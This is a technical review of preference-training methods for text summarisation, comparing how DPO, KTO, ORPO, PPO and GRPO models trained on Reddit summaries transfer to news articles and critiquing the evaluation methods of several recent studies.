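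The same reward model produced the labels and judged the results, so the 92% shows that the method learned that model's preferences well, but it is weaker evidence that people would prefer the output. On chat data judged by GPT-4, the method scored 74.0%, a modest gain over DPO's 71.1%. On the same data, DPO with a length penalty came second (83.9%) when a reward model judged the replies and last (58.0%) when GPT-4 did.

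The theory also assumes that the reference model wrote the summaries in the training pairs. In OpenAI's Reddit data, other models and the posters wrote them, so the weights are only a rough correction. Barla and colleagues avoid this assumption by training several DPO models on separate parts of the data. Their method favours responses to which all the models assign high probability, and they report gains over DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

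### Whether the best checkpoint on Reddit is the best on news

No study discussed here has tested whether the checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that does best on Reddit also does best on news. OpenAI's 2020 curve comes from Reddit posts, and the 2024 and 2025 experiments used Reddit posts and chat data.

The quality of news summaries could peak earlier in training than that of Reddit summaries if longer training strengthens Reddit habits, such as ending with a question. It could also peak later, because added length might still bring useful facts into short news summaries after it has stopped helping on Reddit.

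The test would take few resources compared with the training. A researcher could save eight or ten checkpoints from one run and have a judge compare each one's summaries with the references for 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 news articles. The difference between two checkpoints' win rates on the same articles would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, small enough to locate a clear peak. A developer without news examples has to choose a checkpoint using Reddit data alone. If the Reddit and news win rates peak far apart in training, that checkpoint's results on news would understate how well preference training can transfer.

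## Six training methods compared on news articles, 2026

Earlier transfer experiments each compared only a few training methods. In January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues trained models with six methods on the same Reddit data and tested them all on news. They concluded that offline methods such as DPO specialise too much in their training dataset, and that online methods such as PPO transfer better. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO's generalisation gap was much larger than PPO's, but the two methods won almost equally often on news. The conclusion also depends on whether one DPO model had SFT first, which the paper reports inconsistently.

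### One set-up for six methods

The researchers trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B for one pass through about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's comparisons. To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's weights and trains small matrices added to its layers.

The six methods were SFT, DPO, PPO and the newer KTO, ORPO and GRPO. In the main setting, called "source-only", a model went through SFT and then preference training, both on Reddit. With DPO, KTO and ORPO, the researchers also tried "direct alignment", which skips SFT.

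The judge was GPT-5-nano, whose judgments the researchers had compared with people's only on question answering. They tested the last checkpoint of every run, although with DPO on Reddit posts an earlier checkpoint is often the best.

### KTO, ORPO and GRPO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single summaries labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. The name comes from two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO the reference point is K, the average KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model:

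v = β ( log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − K )

loss for a desirable summary = 1 − σ(v)

loss for an undesirable summary = 1 − σ(−v)

Training raises v for desirable summaries and lowers it for undesirable ones. The loss flattens out when v is very high or very low. A desirable summary with a v of −5 has a loss of 0.99, but a small change in v barely alters that loss, so examples that strongly contradict what the model has learned have little effect on KTO training. Such examples have the largest effect in DPO, so KTO may be less affected by mistaken labels.

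Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one loss and has no reference model. For a pair in which the labeller preferred a to b,

loss = −log π(a|x) − λ log σ( log( odds(a) / odds(b) ) )

where odds(y) = π(y|x) / (1 − π(y|x)). The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred summary, and the second shrinks as the odds of a rise above those of b. Karouzos and colleagues set λ to 0.1. If the model gives a a probability of 40% and b 20%, the SFT term is 0.92 and the preference term only 0.03. ORPO with this setting is therefore mostly imitation of the preferred summaries.

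Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that needs no value function to estimate the expected reward. The model writes a group of summaries of the same post, and the program compares each one's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give A values of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes summaries with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Rewards of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 give the same four values, so a tiny and perhaps random difference between summaries can affect training as much as a large one.

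### Llama's results

These are the Llama win rates the researchers compare in their text, with each method's change from the SFT model in percentage points. KTO and ORPO have a second set of results, discussed below.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Change on Reddit | Change on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 | −14.60 | −20.11 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 | – | – |
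| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 | +30.30 | +22.02 |
| KTO | 79.00% | 41.00% | 38.00 | +19.43 | +4.93 |
| ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 | +1.39 | −0.77 |
| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 | −15.27 | +23.62 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 | +3.00 | +22.71 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO all won between 58% and 60% of their comparisons on news, although PPO and GRPO had much smaller gaps than the offline methods. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO's gap as nearly ten times GRPO's (the ratio is 8.4). If the judge saw 500 articles per model, the difference between two of these win rates would have a standard error of 3.1 points. The 1.6-point difference between DPO and PPO would reach two standard errors only with about 7,600 articles per model.

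The gaps differ because the methods changed the win rate on Reddit by different amounts. A method's gap equals the SFT model's gap, plus the method's change in win rate on Reddit, minus its change on news. For DPO that is 23.50 + 30.30 − 22.02 = 31.78, and for PPO it is 23.50 − 15.27 − 23.62 = −15.39. If the PPO model had kept the SFT model's win rate on Reddit, its gap would have been −0.1, so almost all of its negative gap comes from getting worse at summarising Reddit posts. Of these models, DPO is clearly the one to choose for summarising both kinds of text.

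A model trained on Reddit could be called over-specialised if it got worse on news, or if it improved less on news than on Reddit. No method here made a model much worse on news, since the lowest news win rate after preference training was within a point of SFT's. Some methods did bring smaller gains on news, however. On the Bradley–Terry scale, DPO's lead over SFT fell from 1.80 points on Reddit to 0.90 on news, and KTO's fell from 0.94 to 0.21. KTO is the clearest example of over-specialisation in the table, while DPO is a milder one that still produced good news summaries.

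### A PPO model that got worse on its training data

Oddly, the PPO model's win rate on Reddit ended slightly below the untrained base model's, even though it was trained on Reddit posts with a reward model trained on judgements of Reddit summaries. In earlier experiments, PPO had raised win rates on Reddit well above SFT's. Training clearly changed this model, though, because its win rate on news rose by almost 24 points.

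Length could explain both results. OpenAI's larger reward model gave higher scores to longer summaries, and models trained on Reddit usually write news summaries that are too short. If PPO made the model's summaries longer, its news summaries would have moved closer to the length of the highlights, while its Reddit summaries might have become too wordy for a judge instructed to value concision. An easy check would be to compare the average lengths of the SFT and PPO models' summaries on both datasets.

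PPO's negative gap could also come from a recording error. Another of the study's PPO models, trained with news data, has a Reddit win rate of 71.87% in the results table and 31.87% in the text. A mistake of that size in the source-only row would make the gap positive.

### Whether the DPO model had SFT first

The layout of Karouzos and colleagues' results table suggests that DPO scored 89.87% on Reddit without prior SFT, although in the text they call this a source-only result, which by their definition means that SFT came first. The table has five rows for each offline method and four for each online one. The extra row fits direct alignment, which they tried only with the offline methods, and it appears to come before the source-only row. In a separate table, they label one DPO model as having had SFT on news, and its figures appear in the results table where this order would put them.

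If the order is right, the results are as follows:

| Method | Reddit, no SFT | News, no SFT | Reddit, after SFT | News, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 85.17% | 38.29% |
| KTO | 79.00% | 41.00% | 81.06% | 51.10% |
| ORPO | 64.22% | 47.60% | 60.96% | 35.30% |
| PPO | – | – | 44.30% | 59.69% |
| GRPO | – | – | 62.57% | 58.78% |

Of the gaps that the researchers quote for the three offline methods, DPO's and KTO's then come from models without SFT, and ORPO's from a model with it. Swapping the two rows for all three methods would not fix this mismatch, because ORPO's setting would still differ from that of the other two.

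This reading makes the case against offline methods much stronger. Among models that had SFT first, PPO and GRPO had win rates of 59% to 60% on news, while the offline methods had win rates of 35% to 51%. The online methods would then have better news summaries as well as smaller gaps. DPO would have clearly over-specialised, gaining 25.6 points over SFT on Reddit but only 2.2 on news, leaving a gap of 46.88 points.

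But it would also weaken the case that offline training caused the problem. The DPO model without SFT learned from the same fixed pairs with the same loss, and it did about as well on news as PPO and GRPO. The problem would then be the combination of SFT on Reddit and DPO. SFT may train the model to write short, Reddit-like summaries, and DPO may then keep it close to that starting point, whereas DPO without SFT keeps it close to the pretrained model.

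KTO does not fit this account, because SFT raised KTO's win rate on news by 10 points but lowered DPO's by 20 and ORPO's by 12. Each setting has only one reported result, so these changes may partly reflect variation between training runs. The researchers have released their code, so repeating each of the two DPO runs a few times would show which figures belong to which model and how much they vary.

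### OLMo's results

OLMo-3-7B already summarised news articles much better than Llama before fine-tuning, and most of the training made little difference to its performance. The labels below follow the same row order.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.78% | 39.14% | 2.64 |
| SFT | 43.09% | 39.04% | 4.05 |
| DPO, no SFT | 40.74% | 41.70% | −0.96 |
| DPO after SFT | 41.10% | 40.10% | 1.00 |
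| KTO, no SFT | 41.40% | 40.00% | 1.40 |
| KTO after SFT | 40.88% | 39.64% | 1.24 |
| ORPO, no SFT | 40.10% | 40.74% | −0.64 |
| ORPO after SFT | 67.27% | 54.00% | 13.27 |
| PPO | 48.21% | 41.70% | 6.51 |
| GRPO | 51.10% | 42.80% | 8.30 |

The pattern from Llama does not hold here. DPO and KTO had smaller gaps than PPO and GRPO, but ORPO after SFT, which had the largest gap, had the highest win rate on news by 11 points. The model with the smallest gap was one of the worst summarisers in the table.

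Both DPO models, both KTO models and ORPO without SFT stayed within 3 points of the base model on both datasets. They had little new skill to transfer, so their small gaps are not a sign of good transfer. OLMo could learn from these pairs, because DPO reached 88% on Reddit when the preceding SFT included some news articles. The learning rate or another setting may have been wrong for the runs that failed. Only one offline run had much effect, so OLMo's results neither confirm nor refute the claim about offline methods.

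The same study's question-answering test is another place to look for the pattern. Llama models trained on answers from the forum AskEngineers had these win rates there and on the cooking forum AskCulinary:

| Training | AskEngineers | AskCulinary |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| DPO after SFT | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 54.9% | 62.0% |

DPO matched GRPO on the unfamiliar forum and beat it by 9 points on the familiar one. This is only mild evidence against over-specialisation, because the forums are similar and the base model did almost as well on cooking as any of the trained models.

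### Small gaps on Reddit summaries

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), presented at an EACL student workshop in March, gives an even clearer example of a misleading gap. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B to follow general instructions, and the preference-trained models also learned from safety examples. Less than 1% of the instruction examples were requests for a summary. The unseen dataset this time was TL;DR, with 1,311 Reddit posts.

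The researchers used a classifier to find summaries with unsupported claims. For conciseness, Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each output was at least as concise as the reference. These are the results at a temperature of 0.1:

| Method | Concise, general instructions | Concise, Reddit summaries | Gap in conciseness | Factual, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.3% | 53.8% | 12.5 | 83.0% |
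| DPO | 49.0% | 54.1% | −5.1 | 82.8% |
| KTO | 43.0% | 54.4% | −11.4 | 82.9% |
| ORPO | 65.0% | 53.7% | 11.3 | 82.9% |
| PPO | 64.2% | 54.3% | 9.9 | 83.2% |
| Best-of-16 | 60.1% | 29.1% | 31.0 | 82.0% |

Apart from best-of-16, all the methods' summaries scored within 0.7 points of one another on conciseness and 0.4 points on factuality, which is less than the standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.0 points. Janiak and colleagues wrote that DPO and KTO "performed exceptionally well" on the summaries, considering their low scores on familiar instructions. But DPO and KTO had negative gaps only because their responses to ordinary instructions were long-winded.

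Best-of-16 did much worse on conciseness. Its reward model was trained on general instructions, where the preferred answers tended to be longer, so it probably scored longer summaries higher too. A reward model can therefore carry a preference from chat over to summaries, where it is unsuitable.

At a temperature of 1.0, the SFT model's factuality fell to 75.8%, while DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO stayed between 80.5% and 81.2%. That difference is about three standard errors, so preference training seems to have made the summaries less prone to error under random sampling. All four methods helped about equally, which does not support a divide between online and offline training.

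A summary can do well on these measures by being short and accurate but still miss the point of the post. The study also did not test which summary was better overall. The judge agreed with human annotators on conciseness only 63% of the time, its lowest rate on any quality.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Karouzos and colleagues attribute their results to the source of the training summaries. The offline methods train on a fixed set of summary pairs, so they can keep strengthening any feature that separates preferred from rejected summaries, including features that matter only on Reddit. PPO and GRPO learn from summaries the model generates during training, and the KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

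The anchor is a weak part of this explanation. DPO and KTO also have a reference model, although it restrains them mainly on old summaries that the trained model may no longer write. ORPO has no reference model, so by this explanation it should have specialised most. But Llama's gap was smaller with ORPO than with DPO or KTO, both with and without SFT. The strength of PPO's anchor is also unclear, because one version of the paper gives the KL coefficient as 0.01 and another as 0.10.

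Training on fresh samples is a more plausible advantage of PPO and GRPO, but a limited one. The samples are still summaries of Reddit posts, and the reward model that scores them was trained on the same fixed pairs as DPO. If that reward model had learned to give higher scores to habits specific to Reddit, PPO and GRPO would have trained the model to write that way.

The researchers also credit exploration in online training with keeping summaries varied. Their figures for Llama models trained only on Reddit don't support this well. They measured variety among 16 summaries of the same news article, using the Sentence-BERT measure for meaning and EAD for wording:

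| Measure | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

PPO had the least variety on both measures. GRPO kept more variety of meaning than DPO and ORPO, but less variety of wording than any offline method. If the KL penalty had kept the PPO model close to the SFT model, the PPO model should have kept more of the SFT model's variety.

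DPO and ORPO also used a learning rate ten times that of PPO and GRPO. The DPO model may therefore have moved much further from its starting point, which can strengthen Reddit habits in either kind of training. Learning rate can't be the only cause, because KTO had the lowest rate and still had a large gap. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would remove some of the uncertainty. A more direct test would be to train two models with the DPO loss and otherwise identical settings, one on the fixed pairs and one on pairs of its own summaries ranked by a reward model.

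A similar dispute in 2025 and 2026, based mostly on reasoning tasks, concerned the slogan "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes" (RL is reinforcement learning). In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. GRPO raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. But GRPO had learned from eight attempts at each problem. When SFT also had eight, it generalised about as well, and with a suitable mixture of solutions it did better. SFT still depended on reinforcement learning, because 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model already trained that way. These results may not carry over to summarisation, since a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not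 the quality of a summary, and the dispute concerns SFT more than DPO. The main lesson for summarisation is that a fair comparison of online and offline methods should give them similar numbers of training summaries.

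## Adding data from the new dataset, 2026

A developer who wants to summarise news may have many articles, and even summaries of them, but no human judgements of which summaries are better. Karouzos and colleagues tested several ways of training a model in this situation. Adding journalists' highlights to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made Llama-3.1-8B much better at summarising news. Replacing the highlights with summaries by a larger language model raised its win rate much further, but some of that gain is probably due to the test, because it compares the same two kinds of summary as the training data.

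### Three ways to use news articles

The simplest option is to run SFT on news articles and their highlights, then train on the Reddit preferences as before. Another is to run SFT on Reddit and news together. Both options use human-written news summaries but no judgements of them.

The third option, pseudo-labelling, uses artificial judgements in place of the missing human ones. A larger model, the teacher, summarises each news article, and a program records its summary as preferred to the journalist's highlights. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each article. Karouzos and colleagues ran SFT on the teacher's summaries, then used the artificial preference pairs for preference training. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on those pairs.

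The table shows Llama's win rates on news. The two middle columns give results after preference training on the Reddit pairs, and the last column gives results after training on the teacher's pairs.

| Training after SFT | SFT on Reddit and news | SFT on news | SFT on the teacher's news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.31% | 54.90% | 83.37% |
| DPO | 68.50% | 56.82% | 78.50% |
| KTO | 55.40% | 56.41% | 83.01% |
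| ORPO | 57.03% | 57.10% | 82.38% |
| PPO | 58.10% | 60.14% | 61.42% |
| GRPO | 60.74% | 63.09% | 80.19% |

### Training on journalists' highlights

After SFT on Reddit alone, Llama won 36.07% of its comparisons on news, with a generalisation gap of 23.50 points. SFT on both datasets cut the gap to 4.25 points. This was a real improvement because the win rate rose on both datasets, by 21 points on news and 2 points on Reddit.

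Adding the highlights mostly brought the other methods up to the 59% to 60% that PPO and GRPO had reached without any news data. Only DPO after SFT on both datasets did clearly better.

Training on Reddit preferences still improved news summaries in some cases. DPO added 11 points to the model given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on both datasets, and GRPO added 8 to the model given SFT on news. These gains are evidence of transfer because SFT had already trained the models on news summaries, so preference training was not just teaching the format. But DPO added only 2 points after SFT on news, and KTO and ORPO never changed the result by much more than that.

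The results for OLMo-3-7B were different. Adding highlights to SFT left its news win rate at about 40%, but DPO on Reddit preferences then raised it to 66.90% after SFT on both datasets and to 60.40% after SFT on news alone. Without highlights, DPO had barely changed OLMo on either dataset, probably because those runs had failed, so the rise is weak evidence about the value of news data.

### The order of the SFT stages

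Karouzos and colleagues also ran SFT on the two datasets one after the other. The table compares these models with those that had a single SFT stage.

| SFT | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 66.20% | 54.90% |
| News, then Reddit | 67.23% | 56.40% |
| Reddit only | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| Reddit, then news | 61.00% | 35.22% |

The researchers concluded that a model should learn the style of the new dataset first, as a stable foundation, and that learning it last damages skills the model already has. This is hard to believe, because a model that finishes its training on news should summarise news about as well as one trained only on news, yet it scored 20 points lower.

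Each two-stage model scores within 1.5 points of the model trained only on its first stage, as if the second stage had no effect. Mistakenly swapping the two-stage models' labels would produce the same pattern, because the most recent training usually has the most influence. In that case, the advice would be to finish training with news instead.

Another result makes it less likely that the second stage did nothing. DPO directly after SFT on news had win rates of 67.83% on Reddit and 56.82% on news. With a stage of SFT on Reddit in between, the win rates were 91.88% and 65.56%. The extra stage clearly mattered, although these are single runs and some of the difference could be chance. Repeating both training sequences would settle the question with little compute.

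### Pseudo-labelling as imitation

The made-up pairs contain very little information about preferences. The teacher's summary is always labelled as the preferred one, whether or not it is better, so all a model can learn from the pairs is to write like the teacher and unlike a journalist. SFT on the teacher's summaries already teaches it to write like the teacher.

Pseudo-labelling here is essentially distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The results fit this. None of the five preference methods improved on Llama's 83.37% after SFT. OLMo's summaries won 70.54% on news after SFT on the teacher's summaries, and DPO, the best preference method, added less than 2 points. Pseudo-labelling can produce a summariser that wins often on news, but that success does not show that human preferences carry over from Reddit.

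PPO did much worse, scoring 22 points below SFT. One possible cause is the reward model, which had learned only to distinguish the teacher's summaries from the highlights. After SFT, nearly everything the model writes resembles the teacher's work, so the reward is little help in identifying its best summaries. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO used the same kind of reward and lost only 3 points.

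The model also needed surprisingly little data to imitate the teacher. The full news dataset has 287,000 examples. These are Llama's results with all of the pseudo-labelled data and with a tenth of it:

| Training | News, all data | News, 10% | Reddit, all data | Reddit, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.37% | 83.68% | 95.70% | 92.75% |
| DPO | 78.50% | 77.08% | 95.79% | 96.30% |
| KTO | 83.01% | 84.38% | 95.37% | 95.30% |
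| ORPO | 82.38% | 82.58% | 96.80% | 92.26% |

On news, no method lost more than 1.5 points, and three of the four did slightly better with less data. The researchers took this as a sign that the data's relevance to the new dataset matters more than its quantity. One would also expect this result if the model were mostly learning something simple, such as how long a summary should be and how to begin it.

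### The domain of the data and the quality of the teacher

The teacher is a much larger model, so training on its summaries might have helped regardless of their subject. As a control, Karouzos and colleagues had it summarise Reddit posts instead. DPO on the Reddit summaries gave a 62.88% win rate on news, compared with 78.50% for DPO on the teacher's news summaries. The researchers inferred that the domain of the data matters more than the quality of the teacher.

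The control shows that the full gain depends on which of this teacher's texts the model is trained on. But it kept the teacher the same and changed only the texts, so it can't show how much the teacher's quality matters. Testing that would require a weaker teacher to summarise the same news articles.

The closest thing to such a test is the comparison between the teacher and the journalists. On news, SFT on the journalists' highlights won 54.90% and SFT on the teacher's summaries won 83.37%. Changing the writer therefore made a difference of 28 points, compared with 16 for changing the domain. The domain comparison used DPO rather than SFT, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that the domain matters more.

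The results on Reddit are a bigger problem for the inference. If the domain of the data were the main factor, models trained on Reddit posts should win more often on Reddit posts. These are the win rates on Reddit after SFT alone:

| Writer of the training summaries | Trained on Reddit posts | Trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.57% | 66.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.41% | 95.70% |

The models trained on news did better on Reddit, regardless of who wrote the summaries. With the teacher's summaries, the difference was 23 points. The size of the news dataset probably isn't the reason, since training on a tenth of it still gave 92.75%.

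Something similar happened with question answering. Llama trained on the teacher's answers to cooking questions won 72.79% of its comparisons on engineering questions, while Llama trained with SFT on real engineering answers won 60.74%. The training data's relevance to the domain cannot explain either result.

### What the win rate rewards

The training pairs rank the teacher's summary above the human reference, and the win rate measures how often the judge chooses the model's summary over that reference. A model can therefore raise its win rate by learning any feature that distinguishes the teacher's writing from the journalists', as long as the judge also favours that feature. GPT-5-nano, the judge, seems to favour such features, since it nearly always chose the teacher's own summaries over the journalists' highlights.

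Some of these differences are improvements. The highlights are clipped ("Celtic were denied place in Scottish Cup final"), and full sentences that cover the whole article are easier to use. The teacher's prompt asked for summaries that were "accurate, comprehensive, well-structured, and appropriately concise".

The summaries also differ in length, but Karouzos and colleagues did not report their lengths or correct the win rates for length. In the three examples they printed, the DPO model trained on pseudo-labels wrote 96, 100 and 104 words, compared with 42 to 50 for the reference highlights and 31 to 49 for a DPO model trained only on Reddit. These examples were chosen to illustrate another point and are not a fair sample, but summaries twice as long as the references are a serious concern because judges tend to favour the longer of two summaries.

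Length could also explain the odd results on Reddit. The posters' own summaries are short, and a model that has learned to write 100 words about a news article may write nearly as much about a Reddit post. A model trained on short Reddit summaries would not have this advantage in length. But the judge's instructions asked for concision, so this remains a guess until somebody counts the words.

A longer summary isn't always more complete. One of the printed articles argues for video technology in football after Celtic missed the Scottish Cup final because of an unpunished handball. The highlights lead with that incident, but the pseudo-labelled model's 104-word summary covers FIFA, Frank Lampard and the World Cup in Russia and omits both Celtic and the handball.

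No human rated these news summaries, so the 83% win rate is good evidence that GPT-5-nano tends to choose them over the highlights, but weak evidence about how much better they are for a reader. In a fairer test, human judges would compare summaries from the pseudo-labelled model directly with those from the model trained on highlights, at matched lengths.

### Repetitive summaries

Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues reported these scores for variety among 16 Llama summaries of the same news article:

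| Training | Meaning, SFT on news | Meaning, pseudo-labels | Wording, SFT on news | Wording, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| KTO | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| ORPO | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GRPO | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

SFT on the teacher's summaries had already reduced the variety of meaning to 0.07, so the offline preference methods did not cause the loss. The likelier cause is imitating a single model. Many journalists wrote the highlights, but one teacher wrote all the pseudo-labelled summaries. They were also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even likelier. If the teacher would choose between two words 70% and 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, it chooses them 77% and 23% of the time at 0.7. Over ten such choices, the chance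 of picking the likelier word every time rises from 2.8% to 7.3%. The small model learns these sharpened probabilities and reproduces them even at a temperature of 1.

PPO and GRPO started from this SFT model, so they must have increased the variety, which is unusual for reinforcement learning. PPO's extra variety came with a much lower win rate and may just reflect worse summaries. GRPO looks like a better compromise, with more than three times the SFT model's variety of meaning and a win rate only 3 points lower.

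Repetition across articles matters more to a reader than similarity among summaries of one article. The three printed examples, about food trends, a Greek island and football rules, all start with "The article discusses", then say what the author argues or describes, and then add what else the article mentions or recommends. The researchers found this pattern in about 10% of the model's summaries and 0.2% of the human references. Although the pattern is about fifty times as common in the model's summaries, most of them don't follow it, so the examples make the problem look more general than it is.

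The judge can't detect that summaries of different articles share a template, because it sees one article at a time. The diversity scores miss this too, since they compare summaries of the same article. Kirk and colleagues' measure of diversity across different texts would be more suitable, and counting the most common opening words would catch this particular template.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling for high-stakes tasks where reliability matters most, but their evidence shows only that the model is consistent. A model that made the same mistake in all 16 summaries of an article would also score low on variety, and the researchers did not check the news summaries for errors.

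### Better judgements of machine-written summaries

Other research suggests that a model's judgements can add more than imitation if they distinguish good summaries from bad ones, whoever wrote them. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected summaries from 13 systems, three of them older systems that were not large language models. The documents came from seven domains, including news, medicine and meetings. Llama-3-70B rated the summaries, and the researchers used the ratings to build preference pairs for training Llama-3-8B with DPO.

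When the larger model gave each summary an overall score from 1 to 5, it nearly always favoured summaries by large language models. The older systems produced 74% of the rejected summaries, so these pairs resembled the pseudo-labels, where the preferred summary usually came from one kind of system. When the larger model instead checked each sentence for accuracy and each key fact for coverage, the older systems produced 31% of the rejected summaries and 19% of the preferred ones.

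The detailed ratings worked much better than the overall scores. In a human evaluation of accuracy, completeness and conciseness, the average score rose from 0.774 before DPO to 0.820 with overall scores and 0.879 with detailed ratings. Unlike in the pseudo-labelling experiment, DPO also clearly beat SFT trained on the highest-rated summaries, probably because these pairs contained information that the preferred summaries alone did not. But Song and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven domains, so they did not measure transfer.

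In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared only machine-written summaries, so they never ranked machine text above human text. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote imitation Reddit posts and two summaries of each, and a larger model voted 32 times on which summary was better. Llama-3.1-8B won up to 72% of its comparisons on real Reddit posts after training on these pairs, against 59% after training on 10,000 of OpenAI's human comparisons. The synthetic pairs cost about 2 cents each, and the researchers estimated that a human pair would cost $1.30.

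Here the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter summaries, averaging 92 tokens compared with 213 for those trained on human preferences, so a judge's preference for longer summaries can't explain their success. However, the 213-token average may reflect failed training more than human preferences, since some of the models had learned from only 76 human pairs and untrained models averaged 469 tokens. The judge also had strict instructions to reject padded or repetitive summaries. Banerjee and colleagues tested only on Reddit, so their result shows that a good summariser can be trained on synthetic preferences, but not that it will do well on news.

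Like Karouzos and colleagues, both studies found that a fairly small amount of synthetic data gives most of the benefit. Song and colleagues got about three quarters of their gain in automatic scores from 13,000 of their 92,000 pairs. In the other study, Llama's summaries got slightly worse as the budget for synthetic data rose from $300 to $1,000, and the share that stopped mid-sentence rose from 1.6% to 8.1%.

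### Reusing the reward model on new text

Some independent evidence suggests that news summaries benefit from training on similar text. *Can Smaller LLMs do better?* (2025) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on held-out datasets of scientific, medical, legal and news texts. It used no preference training. Annotators rated summaries from adapters trained on other domains at least as good as those from same-domain adapters in only 10% of cases for news, but in 64% for law. The value of same-domain data therefore seems to vary a lot, and it may matter more than usual for news.

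A developer could also keep the human preferences from Reddit and adapt the reward model. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model with two losses. One trains it on preferences from the source domain, and the other makes its internal representations of source and target texts more alike. The second loss needs texts from the target domain but no preferences for them. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the target was another language and from 67.1% to 70.3% when it was noisier text. The gains were modest, and neither test moved from Reddit to news.

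The reward model may not even need adapting. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) applied a reward model trained in one language to summarisers in another, using reinforcement learning or best-of-N. This consistently improved the summaries, and sometimes worked better than a reward model trained in the target language, according to both people and language models. Changing language is probably easier than changing from Reddit to news, because what makes a good summary stays much the same across languages.

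Karouzos and colleagues did not run PPO or GRPO on news articles with the reward model trained on Reddit preferences. This approach is promising because OpenAI's reward model was almost as accurate on news summaries as on Reddit ones in 2020. It would also test more directly whether human preferences transfer, because the model would not learn a teacher model's style.
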